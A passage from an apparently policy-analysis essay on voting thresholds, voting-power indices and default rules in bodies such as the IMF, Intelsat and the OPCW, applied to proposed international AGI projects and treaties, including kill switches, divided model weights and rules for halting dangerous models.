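| Two-thirds | 56.6% (219) | 5.4% (21) | 0.10 | 6 |
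| 80 | 24.9% (93) | 9.4% (35) | 0.38 | 4 |
| 85 | 18.0% (37) | 10.2% (21) | 0.57 | 3 |

The large member has a veto in every row, although its index falls from 100% to 18%. A higher threshold gives the small members more power to block, and at any threshold above 94 each of them has a veto too.

In this body, a two-thirds threshold matches power to votes more closely than any other. The large member has 52% of the votes and 56.6% of the power, and each small member has 6% of the votes and 5.4% of the power. But six of the eight small members would have to unite to block a proposal. A negotiator who looked only for a match between votes and power would choose two-thirds, and the small members would find it hard to block the large member's proposals.

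Słomczyński and Życzkowski's formula works badly here because it assumes that no member dominates the total, and the large member, with 52% of the votes, clearly does. The formula puts the best threshold at about 77%, where that member would have an index of 24.9%, less than half its share of the votes.

When the voting threshold rises from two-thirds to 85%, each small member's Banzhaf index almost doubles. But its absolute Banzhaf measure is about 8% at both thresholds, compared with about 14% at a threshold of 80%.

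The row for 80 has the same numbers of swings as the AGI project with its founder condition, because in both cases a proposal needs the largest member and any five of the other eight. For these nine countries, the founder condition therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold to 80%. If the votes changed because countries bought equity, an 80% threshold would give those countries more blocking power, whereas the founder condition always leaves it with the founders.

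### How the original Intelsat limited American control

Intelsat faced a similar problem in 1964, because its votes followed telephone traffic and the United States had more than half of them. Under the interim agreements, new members could together receive at most 17% of the votes, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion. Forethought reports that this kept the American share at 50.5% or more, which implies that it started at about 61%.

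Intelsat's most important decisions needed unanimity or, failing that, the support of the United States plus members with another 12.5% of the votes, so the total required depended on the US share. This rule covered fourteen types of decision, including the budget, satellite launches, contracts and amendments. Procedural questions needed only a majority, which the United States could supply alone.

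This had an advantage over the two-thirds rule for AGI. The margin came on top of the American votes, so the United States always needed partners, even when its share was well above half. A fixed threshold of 60% would have let the United States pass decisions alone at the start, but would have required partners with almost ten percentage points of the vote once its share fell to 50.5%.

The 12.5% also had a political purpose. Non-European members did not have enough votes to supply it, so the United States needed some European support. Europe's members could block a decision if they all refused, but the United Kingdom had insisted that European countries be free to vote separately, so the United States needed to win over only some of them.

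After 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5% for decisions on the satellite system, the budget, contracts and launches. Non-European members could supply that much, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. The margin stayed at 12.5% for amendments and changes to members' shares.

The same rule would work in the founders-only stage of the AGI project. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would have about 2.8% of the votes. With a margin of 12.5%, the United States would need the support of five of them, as it would under the founder condition, and four could block. With a margin of 8.5%, it would need four, because three would have just under 8.4%, and blocking would take five. Four objectors could delay the deployment of a new model by 60 days, but would need a fifth to delay it for longer.

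Intelsat's permanent agreements of 1973 went further and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Substantive decisions of the board of governors needed either two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting shares. A 40% share was enough to prevent a two-thirds majority, but to be sure of blocking a decision, the United States needed at least three other governors on its side.

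When the board disagreed about which threshold applied, the chairman decided whether the question was procedural or substantive, and overruling the chairman took a two-thirds majority. The draft AGI treaty has no such rule, although its two thresholds would make such disputes likely. If they were settled under the threshold for ordinary decisions, the United States could classify a deployment as an ordinary matter and then approve it alone.

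### Double majorities and second routes

The founder condition turns the two-thirds rule into a double majority. The Council of the EU also uses one, requiring 55% of member states with 65% of the population to approve proposals from the European Commission. The International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, can amend its rules only if three-fifths of its members, together holding four-fifths of the votes, approve.

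The development association's rule would lower the share of votes required to amend the IMF's Articles from 85% to 80%, which would end the American veto. Large countries could still easily block amendments. By Petróczy's figures, the United States would need only one partner with more than about 3.5% of the votes, such as Japan or France, and Japan, China, Germany and France could together block an amendment without the United States.

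Another possible reform is to require a majority of countries as well as a majority of the votes for the IMF's ordinary decisions. Any 96 countries could then block a decision, which would give small countries far more blocking power than their votes do. The United States would keep its veto over decisions that need 85% of the votes.

In all of these cases, the second condition can give more groups the power to block but cannot take that power from any group, because a proposal must still meet the first condition. The founder condition therefore cannot remove the American veto, whatever share of the founders it requires.

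A second route to passing a decision makes blocking harder, because a proposal then has to satisfy only one of two conditions. At Intelsat, a proposal could pass this way with the support of all but three governors. Similarly, an EU proposal that falls short on population still passes unless at least four countries oppose it, so the three largest members cannot block it by themselves.

Intelsat's all-but-three rule works as a rare exception on a large board, but it would replace weighted voting on major decisions in the founders-only AGI project. All but three of the nine founders is six, the number the founder condition already requires. Any six founders could therefore pass a major decision whatever their voting weights, and each founder would have a Banzhaf index of 11.1%.

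Requiring the agreement of all but one of the founders would be milder. The United States and any five others could still pass a decision, but the other eight could also pass one without it if they all agreed. This would add one winning group to the existing 93. The United States would lose its veto, but its Banzhaf index would fall only from 24.9% to 24.2%, and its power to prevent action from 1 to 0.98.

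## What blocking a vote does when AI work is allowed or forbidden by default

When a vote fails, the default applies. If an AI model must stay off until members approve it, a group with enough votes to block a decision can keep it off. If the model can run until members vote to withdraw it, the same group can keep it running, even if it is dangerous.

### One threshold, two questions

In the five-member example, A, B, C, D and E hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 votes, and a decision needs 67. Suppose the body votes on whether to allow a model to be deployed. A can prevent deployment alone, because the others have only 60 votes. B and C can also prevent it together, as can B and D, or C, D and E. If the model is already in use and the body votes on whether to require its withdrawal, A or any of these groups can prevent the withdrawal.

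| Members who want the model to run | Their votes | If deployment needs 67 votes | If withdrawal needs 67 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 80 | It runs | It runs |
| A and B | 65 | It stays off | It runs |
| A | 40 | It stays off | It runs |
| B and E | 33 | It stays off | It comes out of use |

The third row is the most worrying. A might have built the model, and the other four might all think it is dangerous. They could easily block it under the first question, but under the second they would be seven votes short of stopping it.

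The default decides the outcome whenever neither side has 67 votes, which happens in 14 of the 32 ways the five members can vote. At a threshold of 51, one side always has enough votes, so the default makes no difference as long as everyone votes. At 85, the default decides the outcome in 24 of the 32 cases. A high threshold therefore makes a body more cautious about AI only if dangerous work is forbidden by default. If such work is allowed by default, raising the threshold makes the work harder to stop.

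Forethought's overview of international organisations cites the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, who argue that stricter voting rules slow decisions but protect members from exploitation, because the majority can outvote fewer of them. This protection works if doing nothing is fairly safe, but fails if a dangerous system is already running, because the members at risk then need to pass a decision themselves.

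### Approving and refusing are the same rule

Requiring 67 of 100 votes to approve a deployment is the same as letting any group with at least 34 votes block it. If members with 34 votes refuse, the others have only 66, which is too few. If members with only 33 votes refuse, the others have the 67 they need to approve it.

Each member also has the same number of swings in both descriptions. At a threshold of 67, E's only swing comes when A and B support a proposal and C and D oppose it. E's 8 votes would either raise support from 65 to 73, enough to pass the proposal, or raise opposition from 27 to 35, past the 34 needed to refuse it. E therefore decides this vote in both descriptions, and every other swing has a counterpart in the same way.

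The Banzhaf index does not distinguish a cautious rule from a permissive one. Under the cautious rule, a model needs 67 votes to run, so 34 votes can stop it. Under the permissive rule, a model runs unless 67 votes are cast to stop it. A's index is 42.9% in both cases, although A alone can stop any model under the first rule and keep any model running under the second. The absolute Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik index are also the same under both rules.

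Coleman's measures do change if "action" always means stopping a model. Under the cautious rule, 23 of the 32 possible groups can stop a model, compared with 9 under the permissive rule.

| Member | Banzhaf index | Power to initiate a stop, cautious rule | Power to prevent a stop, cautious rule | Power to initiate a stop, permissive rule | Power to prevent a stop, permissive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
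| A | 42.9% | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1 |
| B | 23.8% | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| C and D, each | 14.3% | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| E | 4.8% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The two powers swap for every member when the default changes. We therefore need to know whether the action is starting an AI system or stopping one before we can learn much about AI safety from a figure for a country's power to prevent action.

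### What silence means in existing bodies

Requiring 67 votes to approve a deployment is equivalent to requiring 34 votes to stop it only if every member takes a side. Members that do not respond in effect support the default. Suppose that A and B support a deployment, C objects, and D and E do not respond. The supporters have 65 votes, so the deployment does not go ahead if it needs 67 votes in favour. But C has only 15 votes, so the deployment does go ahead if stopping it takes 34 votes against.

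The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) contains both kinds of rule. Members had to consent in writing to the 2023 quota increase, so silence counted against it. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented, short of the required 85%. The United States had not consented, which was enough to hold up the increase. Not every silent member had chosen to be silent, since Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent at that stage.

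The same paper proposed giving members six more months. IMF staff put the extension to the Executive Board on a "lapse of time" basis, under which silence counts as agreement. An IMF decision describes this procedure for regular reviews of members' economies. The Managing Director sets a deadline for objections, and the proposal takes effect if no Director objects. If one does, the Board discusses it on a date already reserved. An objection therefore forces a discussion but, unlike a veto, does not defeat the proposal. The extension needed only a majority of the votes cast.

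The World Trade Organization (WTO) goes further with rulings on trade disputes. A ruling takes effect within 60 days unless a party appeals or members decide by consensus to reject it, according to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*. Rejection therefore requires the agreement of the country that won. Under the earlier trade agreement, GATT, members had to adopt a ruling by consensus, so the losing country could block it.

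The exception for appeals later weakened this default. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, which also require consensus. Some losing countries have since appealed, which keeps the rulings against them from taking effect. A body that lets AI inspections or halts go ahead by default could have the same problem if one country could disable the office that carries them out.

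The IAEA's Board comes closer to treating both sides equally. Under the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, most Board decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstaining helps neither side. But a meeting needs two-thirds of the Board's 35 members, so 12 members could still protect the default by staying away. A simple majority can also add a question to the list of those that require two-thirds. Members who like the current default could use this to make it harder to change later.

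### Defaults in draft AI treaties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out many defaults in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The agreement's Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, and its decisions would need both to agree. A technical body would run the agreement day to day, but either country could veto its decisions.

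| Activity | Default | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden | An exception from the technical body, which either country can veto |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Forbidden | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed | A lower limit from the technical body, which either country can veto |
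| Selling AI chips to another member | Presumption of approval | A refusal by the technical body |
| Selling chip-making equipment to another member | Forbidden | Agreement of both countries |
| Selling either to a non-member | Presumption of denial | Approval by the technical body |
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | No inspection | Agreement of both countries |

Large training runs are forbidden by default, so the two vetoes favour caution. Scher and colleagues see this as a strength, because short-term pressure from one country could not loosen the limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, also makes prohibition the default.

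The same vetoes are much less helpful once something has gone wrong. If monitoring reveals worrying behaviour during training, the technical body can order a pause. But either country can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses. Either country could therefore prevent a training run from starting, but could apparently also keep an approved run going.

The draft has a similar problem with emergency limits. The head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either country could therefore restore the looser limit by withholding its approval.

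Inspections show most clearly how much the default matters. Scher and colleagues model their proposed inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default. Under *Article IX* of the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. Neither the country that requested the inspection nor the country under suspicion votes. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, says on its *Executive Council* page that the Council generally decides matters of substance by two-thirds.

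The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both countries in the dispute sit on it, only the other 39 can vote, and any nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead. Under the AI draft, China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Both could still use their intelligence services, which the draft encourages, but satellites may not reveal what is happening inside a data centre.

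The draft has another way to stop a dangerous project, and this one allows action by default. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, without a prior vote. These are meant as a last resort, and the Council would review each one afterwards. But the Council's decisions need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself. It would therefore be easier for either country to attack a suspected site than to get permission to inspect it, which seems backwards.

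In a two-member body where both members must agree, each has a Banzhaf index of 50%. The index is the same whether they are voting to approve a large training run, extend an emergency limit or inspect a suspected site, but a veto leads to more caution in the first case and less in the other two.

### Kill switches and divided model weights

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project lets any four of the nine founders block a model's deployment. The plan's list of major decisions does not mention withdrawing a model later, and no vote to withdraw one could pass without the United States, even if all eight smaller founders supported it.

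Forethought's safeguards outside the vote partly fill this gap. The leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project creates AGI.

Forethought does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, any of the nine could shut down a model, and each would have the same power over its continued use. New Zealand, for example, could shut down a model that the other eight had voted to deploy. If a shutdown required six founders to agree, any four could keep the model running.

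The project would also encrypt the model's weights, if feasible, and divide them among the founders. Decrypting them would require six of the nine founders, so any four could block decryption. Unlike the vote on deployment, this condition does not give the United States a veto, because the other eight could decrypt the weights without it, though they would have no authority to deploy the model.

Divided weights keep a model off until enough founders act, whereas a kill switch leaves it running until someone acts. If a founder is slow, badly informed or under pressure to stay quiet, its silence favours caution under divided weights and continued use under a kill switch. But once six founders have decrypted a model, four of them cannot undo this by changing their minds, and whoever holds a complete copy may be able to run it in a data centre without a kill switch.

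Scher and colleagues describe two similar options for chips, although their draft includes neither. In one, American and Chinese officials would install kill switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. In the other, new chips would need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The second is closer to divided weights, but it also covers continued use. It would be the more cautious design, because a country could not keep running a dangerous system without the others' active help.

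### Different thresholds for halting and resuming

A body can use different thresholds for halting a model and resuming it. Leech notes that some rules should make decisions difficult, for example to protect minorities, while others should make it easy to respond to urgent events. Halting a dangerous model is urgent, but resuming it usually is not. Members can also recover from a needless delay more easily than from a disaster. Forethought thinks that even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be very valuable.

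A high threshold may also lead to too few halts, because the country that runs a model loses most of the income when it stops, while every country may share the harm if it is dangerous. In the example, A could benefit from keeping a model running even if a halt would be better for the five members as a group.

If resuming a model takes 67 votes, halting it should take at least 34. With a halting threshold of 33, B and E could halt a model, then A, C and D could resume it with their 67 votes, and the two sides could repeat this indefinitely. To prevent this, the two thresholds must add up to more than 100% of the votes.

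#### Needless halts

A low halting threshold will sometimes stop safe models. Suppose each member votes independently, with a 10% chance of voting to halt a safe model and a 70% chance of voting to halt a dangerous one. The table shows how often a halt would pass.

| Votes needed to halt | Smallest groups that can halt | Chance of halting a safe model | Chance of halting a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
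| 34 | A; B and C; B and D; C, D and E | 11.8% | 92.2% |
| 51 | A and one of B, C and D; B, C and D | 2.8% | 78.4% |
| 67 | A, B and one of the others; A, C and D | 0.4% | 58.0% |

A threshold of 67 almost never halts a safe model, but it fails to halt 42% of the dangerous ones. Lowering the threshold to 51 halts about half of those missed models, with few false alarms. Lowering it to 34 halts more, but A can then halt a model alone, and A's mistakes cause most of the needless halts.

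The choice between 34 and 51 depends on how rare and how harmful dangerous models are. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, a threshold of 34 is better only if missing a dangerous model does more than about 65 times as much harm as halting a safe one. That seems likely for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but not for one whose worst failures are expensive mistakes. The percentages are invented, and real members would often make the same mistakes because they would share evidence, but a real body would face the same trade-off.

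#### Misuse by rivals

Countries could also halt a rival's model to gain time for their own. This is a serious problem if halting a model takes 34 votes and restoring it takes 67, because A could halt any model alone and then block its return. With a halting threshold of 51, A would need a partner to halt a model but could still block its return alone.

One solution is to let a halt expire. For example, 34 votes could halt a model for 30 days, and an extension could require 51. A could then delay a rival but not stop it permanently, if the rules prevented A from calling another halt without new evidence. However, the model would start again by default, so a country that wanted a dangerous model back in use could wait for the halt to expire.

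The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with misuse of inspection requests mainly after the inspection. Its Executive Council reviews whether a country abused its right to request one and, if so, considers whether that country should bear some of the cost. This avoids delaying the inspection and still discourages frivolous requests. A similar rule for AI halts might need much larger penalties, because stopping a leading model could cost its owner far more than a chemical inspection costs a factory.

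#### Slow responses

Even a low threshold is of little use if members cannot vote in time. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* normally require at least 72 hours' notice of a meeting whose date the Board has not already set. If an AI body had the same rule, a dangerous model that was allowed by default would keep running for those three days.

The chemical weapons rules avoid this by starting preparations for an inspection as soon as a valid request arrives, while the Council is still considering it. An AI body could likewise let its chief inspector halt a model at once and give members a few days to overrule the decision. This would depend heavily on one official's judgement, and a mistaken halt could cause an emergency if hospitals or power grids relied on the model. Requiring 67 votes to resume could then do more harm than the original fault, so the rules would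 need to let essential services keep running on an older model during the halt.

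## Whether voting power can follow stake and not bargaining leverage

Before members of an AI body choose a threshold, they need to agree on what voting power should be based on. A country's stake could be what it contributes, such as money or computing capacity, or what it stands to lose, which depends on how many people live there and how exposed they are to harm. Bargaining leverage comes from what a country can do outside the vote, such as leaving or refusing to supply chips. The largest contributors will often have the most leverage too, so stake measured by contributions is hard to separate from leverage.

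### What votes could measure

Investment is the simplest measure of stake because members can count it. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project bases votes on investment and gives the United States 52% of them.

Computing capacity is harder to count. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of 500 systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the dataset's total performance and China about 15%. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so these shares are rough.

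Measuring stake by population gives almost the opposite result. The IMF puts the American population at 343 million, about 4% of the world's, while India has about 18% and China about 17%.

The table shows which countries would have a veto under each measure. The bottom row counts India's computing capacity as zero.

| What votes follow | United States | China | India | Veto at a simple majority | Veto at two-thirds | Veto at 85% |
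|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, as in Forethought's plan | 52% | Up to 23%, if it buys equity | Up to 23%, if it buys equity | US | US | US, and any country that buys more than 15% |
| AI computing capacity | 75% | 15% | Small | US | US | US, and perhaps China |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | None | None | China, India |
| Half computing capacity, half population | 40% | 16% | 9% | None | US | US, China |

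The "perhaps" in the second row matters because a difference too small to measure reliably can decide whether most countries have any voting power. Suppose that votes follow computing capacity, the threshold is 85%, and all countries other than the United States and China vote as a single member with 10%. If China has exactly 15% and the United States has 75%, the United States can pass a proposal with either of the other two members. The Banzhaf index is then 60% for the United States and 20% each for China and the rest. If China has slightly more than 15% and the United States slightly less than 75%, nothing can pass without China, and the indices become 50%, 50% and 0%.

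Members would also have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the country where it stands or the country whose company owns it. Any country whose voting share is close to the blocking threshold would have a strong reason to fight over such definitions.

Exposure to harm is the hardest of the four to measure. If an AI system could kill people everywhere, population seems a fair measure because everyone is exposed. If the main danger is cyberattacks, countries whose economies rely more on computers may have more to lose. Countries would probably favour whichever view of the danger gave them more votes.

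One answer is to combine several measures, as the IMF's quota formula does, but members then have to bargain over the weight of each measure. Suppose that votes in an AI body depended only on computing capacity and population. The United States would have a veto at an 85% threshold if computing capacity counted for more than about 15% of the formula. That weight would have to be about 41% for a veto at a two-thirds threshold and 65% at a simple majority. A country that failed to secure a high threshold could therefore still gain a veto by bargaining for more weight on the measure that favors it.

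China's position would hardly change, because its shares of computing capacity and population are similar. With an 85% threshold, it would have a veto if population had any weight.

#### A good fit that could empty the body

If votes were based purely on population, the right threshold could make voting power follow stake quite well. Słomczyński and Życzkowski's formula gives a best threshold of about 63% if every country joined. At that threshold, no country would have a veto, and each would have roughly as much power as its share of the world's people. India and China together would have about 35% of the votes, enough to block a proposal at a two-thirds threshold but not at 63%.

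The United States has three-quarters of the computing capacity in the 2025 dataset but would have about 4% of the votes, and it could stay out. If it did, the body would have little control over AI, even though voting power within it would match stake very closely.

Votes based on computing capacity would avoid this problem, because the leading countries would have good reason to join. However, a country could threaten to withhold the same chips it contributes, so giving it votes for them would also reward its bargaining leverage, whatever term the treaty uses.

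### How countries bargained over the IMF's threshold

Countries also bargain over the threshold. In 1943 Keynes objected that other countries could use the American four-fifths rule to block the United States, but the rule survived. The United States was due to have about 33% of the votes, so its opponents would have needed about 30% of the other countries' votes to block an American proposal.

The American share then fell as other countries grew and new members joined. By 1999 it was 17.55%, too low for a veto under the original rule, but raising the threshold to 85% in 1969 had preserved the veto.

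Raising the threshold from 80% to 85% preserved the American veto, but it also strengthened Keynes's objection by making it easier for rivals of the United States to block decisions. Opponents of an American proposal now need only about 18% of the other members' votes to block it. Japan, China and Germany can block a decision together at 85% but could not at 80%, and the same is true of the enlarged BRICS group.

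That exchange was bad for a country that wanted to pass reforms at the IMF and good for one that mainly wanted to stop them. In either case, voting power did not follow stake. The United States has half the share of votes it had in the 1943 plan, but its power to prevent action in these decisions is still 1.

### A veto that protects itself

Lowering the threshold from 85% to 83% would end the American veto. But the threshold is part of the Articles of Agreement, and the United States can block any amendment to them. Members who wanted to lower it to between 58% and 60%, where members' voting power best matches their share of the votes, would therefore need the approval of the United States, the only country certain to lose a veto.

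The United States could not easily raise the threshold again either. If its share of the votes approached 15%, it might want a threshold of 90%, but the EU's members could block the amendment.

An AI body would probably need to adjust its rules more often than the IMF. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a country that stopped building for a few years would lose most of its share, and votes fixed at the founding would soon be outdated.

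Founders could deal with this by writing the adjustments into the treaty. For example, the body could recalculate votes each year from agreed data, without a vote on the result. The threshold could also expire. It might start at 85% and fall to 75% after ten years unless members with 85% of the votes voted to keep it at 85%. A country with 16% of the votes would then have a veto for the first ten years but could not extend it alone.

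A powerful country would foresee the effect of such a clause and might refuse to sign. Still, it may be easier to persuade a country to accept losing a veto in ten years' time than to give up one it already has.

Even members who agree on the direction of a change can disagree about its pace. According to the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April, changes in quotas should better reflect countries' positions in the world economy and avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. The principles set no numerical limit. In the 2021 update, China's quota share was 7 percentage points below its calculated share. If reviews took place every five years and each narrowed the gap by one point, closing it would take 35 years.

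Members also disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets the principles behind it. Shalal reported for Reuters that in December 2023 the governors asked for possible approaches to a new formula by June 2025. By April 2026, members had agreed to work on a new formula but did not yet have one.

### The IMF's stalled quota increase

The 50% increase in IMF quotas shows how a country can hold up a decision it has already voted for. Governors with nearly 93% of the votes approved the increase, which largely followed a plan the United States had backed, according to Shalal. The plan gave the IMF more permanent resources but delayed any rise in the shares of China, India and Brazil.

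The increase was supposed to take effect by 15 November 2024. Shortly before then, members with little more than a third of quotas had consented, far short of the required 85%. The April 2025 figures come from the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (general review of quotas), and the IMF published another count that autumn.

| Date | Members that had consented | Their share of quotas | Percentage points still needed |
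|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 42 | 36.65% | 48.35 |
| 30 April 2025 | 109 | 70.22% | 14.78 |
| 29 October 2025 | 132 | 72.78% | 12.22 |

From April 2025 onwards, American consent alone would have brought the total past the required 85% of quotas. In voting-power terms, only the United States had a swing, because the other 58 countries that had not consented by October held less than 10% of quotas between them and could not have reached the threshold without it.

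By October 2025, the country that had backed the plan had not consented to it, although China, India and Brazil all had, even though the plan postponed the larger shares they might have hoped for.

The increase comes with a cut in the New Arrangements to Borrow, a credit line that 40 countries and central banks provide to the IMF. As a second condition for the increase, participants providing 90% of the credit line had to consent to the cut. By October 2025, 38 participants providing 83.90% of it had consented, and the United States was one of the two that had not.

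#### What has happened since

The Executive Board has extended the deadline four times, by six months each. The United States cannot stop these extensions alone, but it can keep the increase from taking effect. According to the IMF, the Board extended the deadline to 15 November 2026 on 8 May, three months before Yaregal reported this latest extension.

The American delay comes from Congress. In April 2026 the IMF's Managing Director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). The administration asked for the necessary wording in its fiscal 2027 budget. But the House Appropriations Committee left it out of its bill, as the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, noted.

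In June, Hill (2026), a Republican congressman from Arkansas, offered an alternative in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would have let the United States consent to an increase of SDR 41.5 billion, half its present quota, if Congress also provided the money. One of its several conditions would have required American officials at the IMF to oppose giving China's currency more weight in the SDR unless the Treasury first reported that China had met a list of requirements.

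The House passed its spending bill in July. By then Congress was late with a decision that other countries had expected in 2024, and a temporary law now funds the government until 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs*. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 14 October that the administration was still working to secure approval, but that the IMF had enough resources.

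In late November, after the latest deadline, the IMF page on members' quotas still described only payments under the previous increase. This suggests the new increase had not taken effect, though the page may have been out of date.

The previous increase was also delayed. The IMF began extending its deadline in 2011, and members could not start paying until January 2016. Two members had still not consented to it by October 2025.

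An index of voting power treats each country as a single voter. But in this case the American governor voted yes and Congress has so far withheld its approval, so the veto effectively belongs to legislators who do not vote at the IMF. Hill's amendment shows that a legislator whose consent is necessary can ask for something unrelated in return. An AI treaty could easily run into the same problem, since many countries would need their legislatures to ratify it, fund it or both.

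#### Would a lower threshold have helped?

If the governors had required consent from members with only 70% of quotas, the increase could have taken effect in spring 2025 for the countries that had consented, provided the other condition had also been met.

The United States could then have lost its veto over decisions that need 85% of the votes through the delay, because its share would have fallen to about 12% once the 132 members that had consented by October 2025 had paid. Under the actual rule, the United States keeps its veto while the other members wait.

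A threshold can move leverage from one side to the other, but no voting rule can make Congress provide the American share of the money. The United States was due to supply about 17% of the planned increase, and the 132 members would have supplied about 73%.

The United States also probably would not have accepted a threshold of 70%. The governors set the 85% requirement for consents in the resolution that proposed the increase, and that resolution itself needed 85% of the votes. Because the United States could veto the resolution, it could insist on keeping a veto over its implementation.

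### Do voting rules matter when countries rarely vote?

The IMF usually decides by consensus, so a country's influence may depend more on its money, expertise and allies than on its votes. But Leech argues that the formal rules still shape the bargaining.

The quota increase fits Leech's account fairly well. Countries that wanted larger shares could not have won them against American opposition, so their realistic choice was between an equal increase for everyone and no increase. Even a 93% vote in favor can therefore result from a bargain in which one country's veto ruled out the alternatives from the start.

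However, this doesn't prove that the votes were responsible. The United States was also the largest contributor, and other countries might have accepted its plan for that reason even without a veto. A better test would compare how often the United States gets its way in decisions that need 85% and in those that need a simple majority. It should do so more often in the first group if the veto matters, but the threshold should make little difference if its money matters instead.

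The choice of Managing Director is one case that the voting rules do not fully explain. It needs only a simple majority, which the United States and the EU do not have even together. Yet every Managing Director so far has been European. This custom among powerful countries has lasted eighty years, even though the other members had enough votes to end it. The Diriyah principles call for an open selection based on merit but do not change the selection rule.

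On this evidence, formal votes probably matter most when a country can block a decision alone, because it then has a safe fallback if talks fail, and the other members know this. Small differences in the Banzhaf index between countries without a veto, such as Japan and China, seem unlikely to matter much in a body that rarely counts votes.

An AI body might hold more formal votes than the IMF, because consensus takes time and rival members may not trust a chairman to judge the sense of a meeting. But even if the body worked by consensus, each member could still judge from the voting threshold how badly it needed an agreement.

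### Leaving the body

There is a good argument for linking control to contributions. Countries will be reluctant to fund a body if those that contribute little can decide how to spend the money. A body that ignored this reluctance might distribute votes more fairly but fail to raise any money.

The same reasoning helps to justify the American majority in Forethought's plan. The United States could pursue AGI without the other eight founders, so a joint project has to be better for it than going alone. The other founders would gain an influence over major decisions that they would lack in a purely American project. So even a body in which the United States has a veto can constrain it more than having no body would.

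The objection to basing votes on investment is that it rewards leverage. A country gets more votes because it can walk away, not because it has more to lose from a disaster. A person in Nigeria has as much to lose as a person in California if an AI system kills everyone, but would have almost no say under this system. I can see no voting threshold that fixes this, because the unfairness is in how votes are distributed and in what would happen without an agreement.

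A threshold affects how much membership is worth to a country, but not how well it would do outside. In the five-member example, suppose A leaves with its 40 votes. If a decision still needs 67% of the remaining 60 votes, B gains a veto, because C, D and E together have only 35. B's Banzhaf index rises from 23.8% to 40%, and C, D and E each have an index of 20%. The four can now pass decisions that A used to block, but none applies to A.

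How much this matters depends on what A controls. By the 2025 figures, if the United States left an AI body that every other country had joined, the body's rules would cover 96% of the world's people but only a quarter of the measured computing capacity. If China left instead, the rules would still cover about 85% of the capacity. This difference in leverage would be the same whether the body allocated votes by population, investment or anything else.

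A lower threshold could even make a country more likely to leave, because without a veto it may expect to lose important votes and have less reason to stay. Founders can make leaving slower or more expensive, for example by requiring long notice or keeping a departing member's contributions, but such rules can help only if the departing country obeys them.

### Withholding money or chips

A body can discourage members from withholding contributions by tying votes to what they deliver. The IMF does this in part by giving members new votes only when they pay. Such a rule deters a country most when it is close to losing its veto, as the United States is at the IMF.

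The same penalty would have very little effect on a dominant member. Suppose that a country supplies 75% of an AI body's computing capacity and has 75% of the votes. If it withheld half of its contribution, it would still have 60% of the votes. It would keep its veto under a simple majority unless it withheld more than two-thirds of its contribution, and under a two-thirds threshold unless it withheld at least five-sixths. In either case, the body would lose more than half of its computing capacity before the country lost its veto.

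Some countries also have leverage that none of these measures of stake would capture. The Netherlands has 1.83% of IMF quotas and about 0.2% of the world's people, but Forethought counts it among the countries essential to the supply of advanced chips. In a body that weighted votes by population or computing capacity, the Netherlands could lose almost every vote and still refuse to export the equipment that other members need. Other members could replace a country's money by paying more, but they could not quickly replicate a supply chain that took decades to develop.

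A voting threshold can limit only the leverage that a country exercises through its vote. If the threshold is low enough, a country with less than half the votes cannot block a budget, a safety rule or a change in voting shares until it gets what it wants. But the threshold cannot stop the country from leaving, withholding its money or chips, or ignoring a vote it lost. Against those threats, the other members would have to rely on commitments made in advance, such as delivering chips before the project starts, or on having something the country wants and could not get alone.
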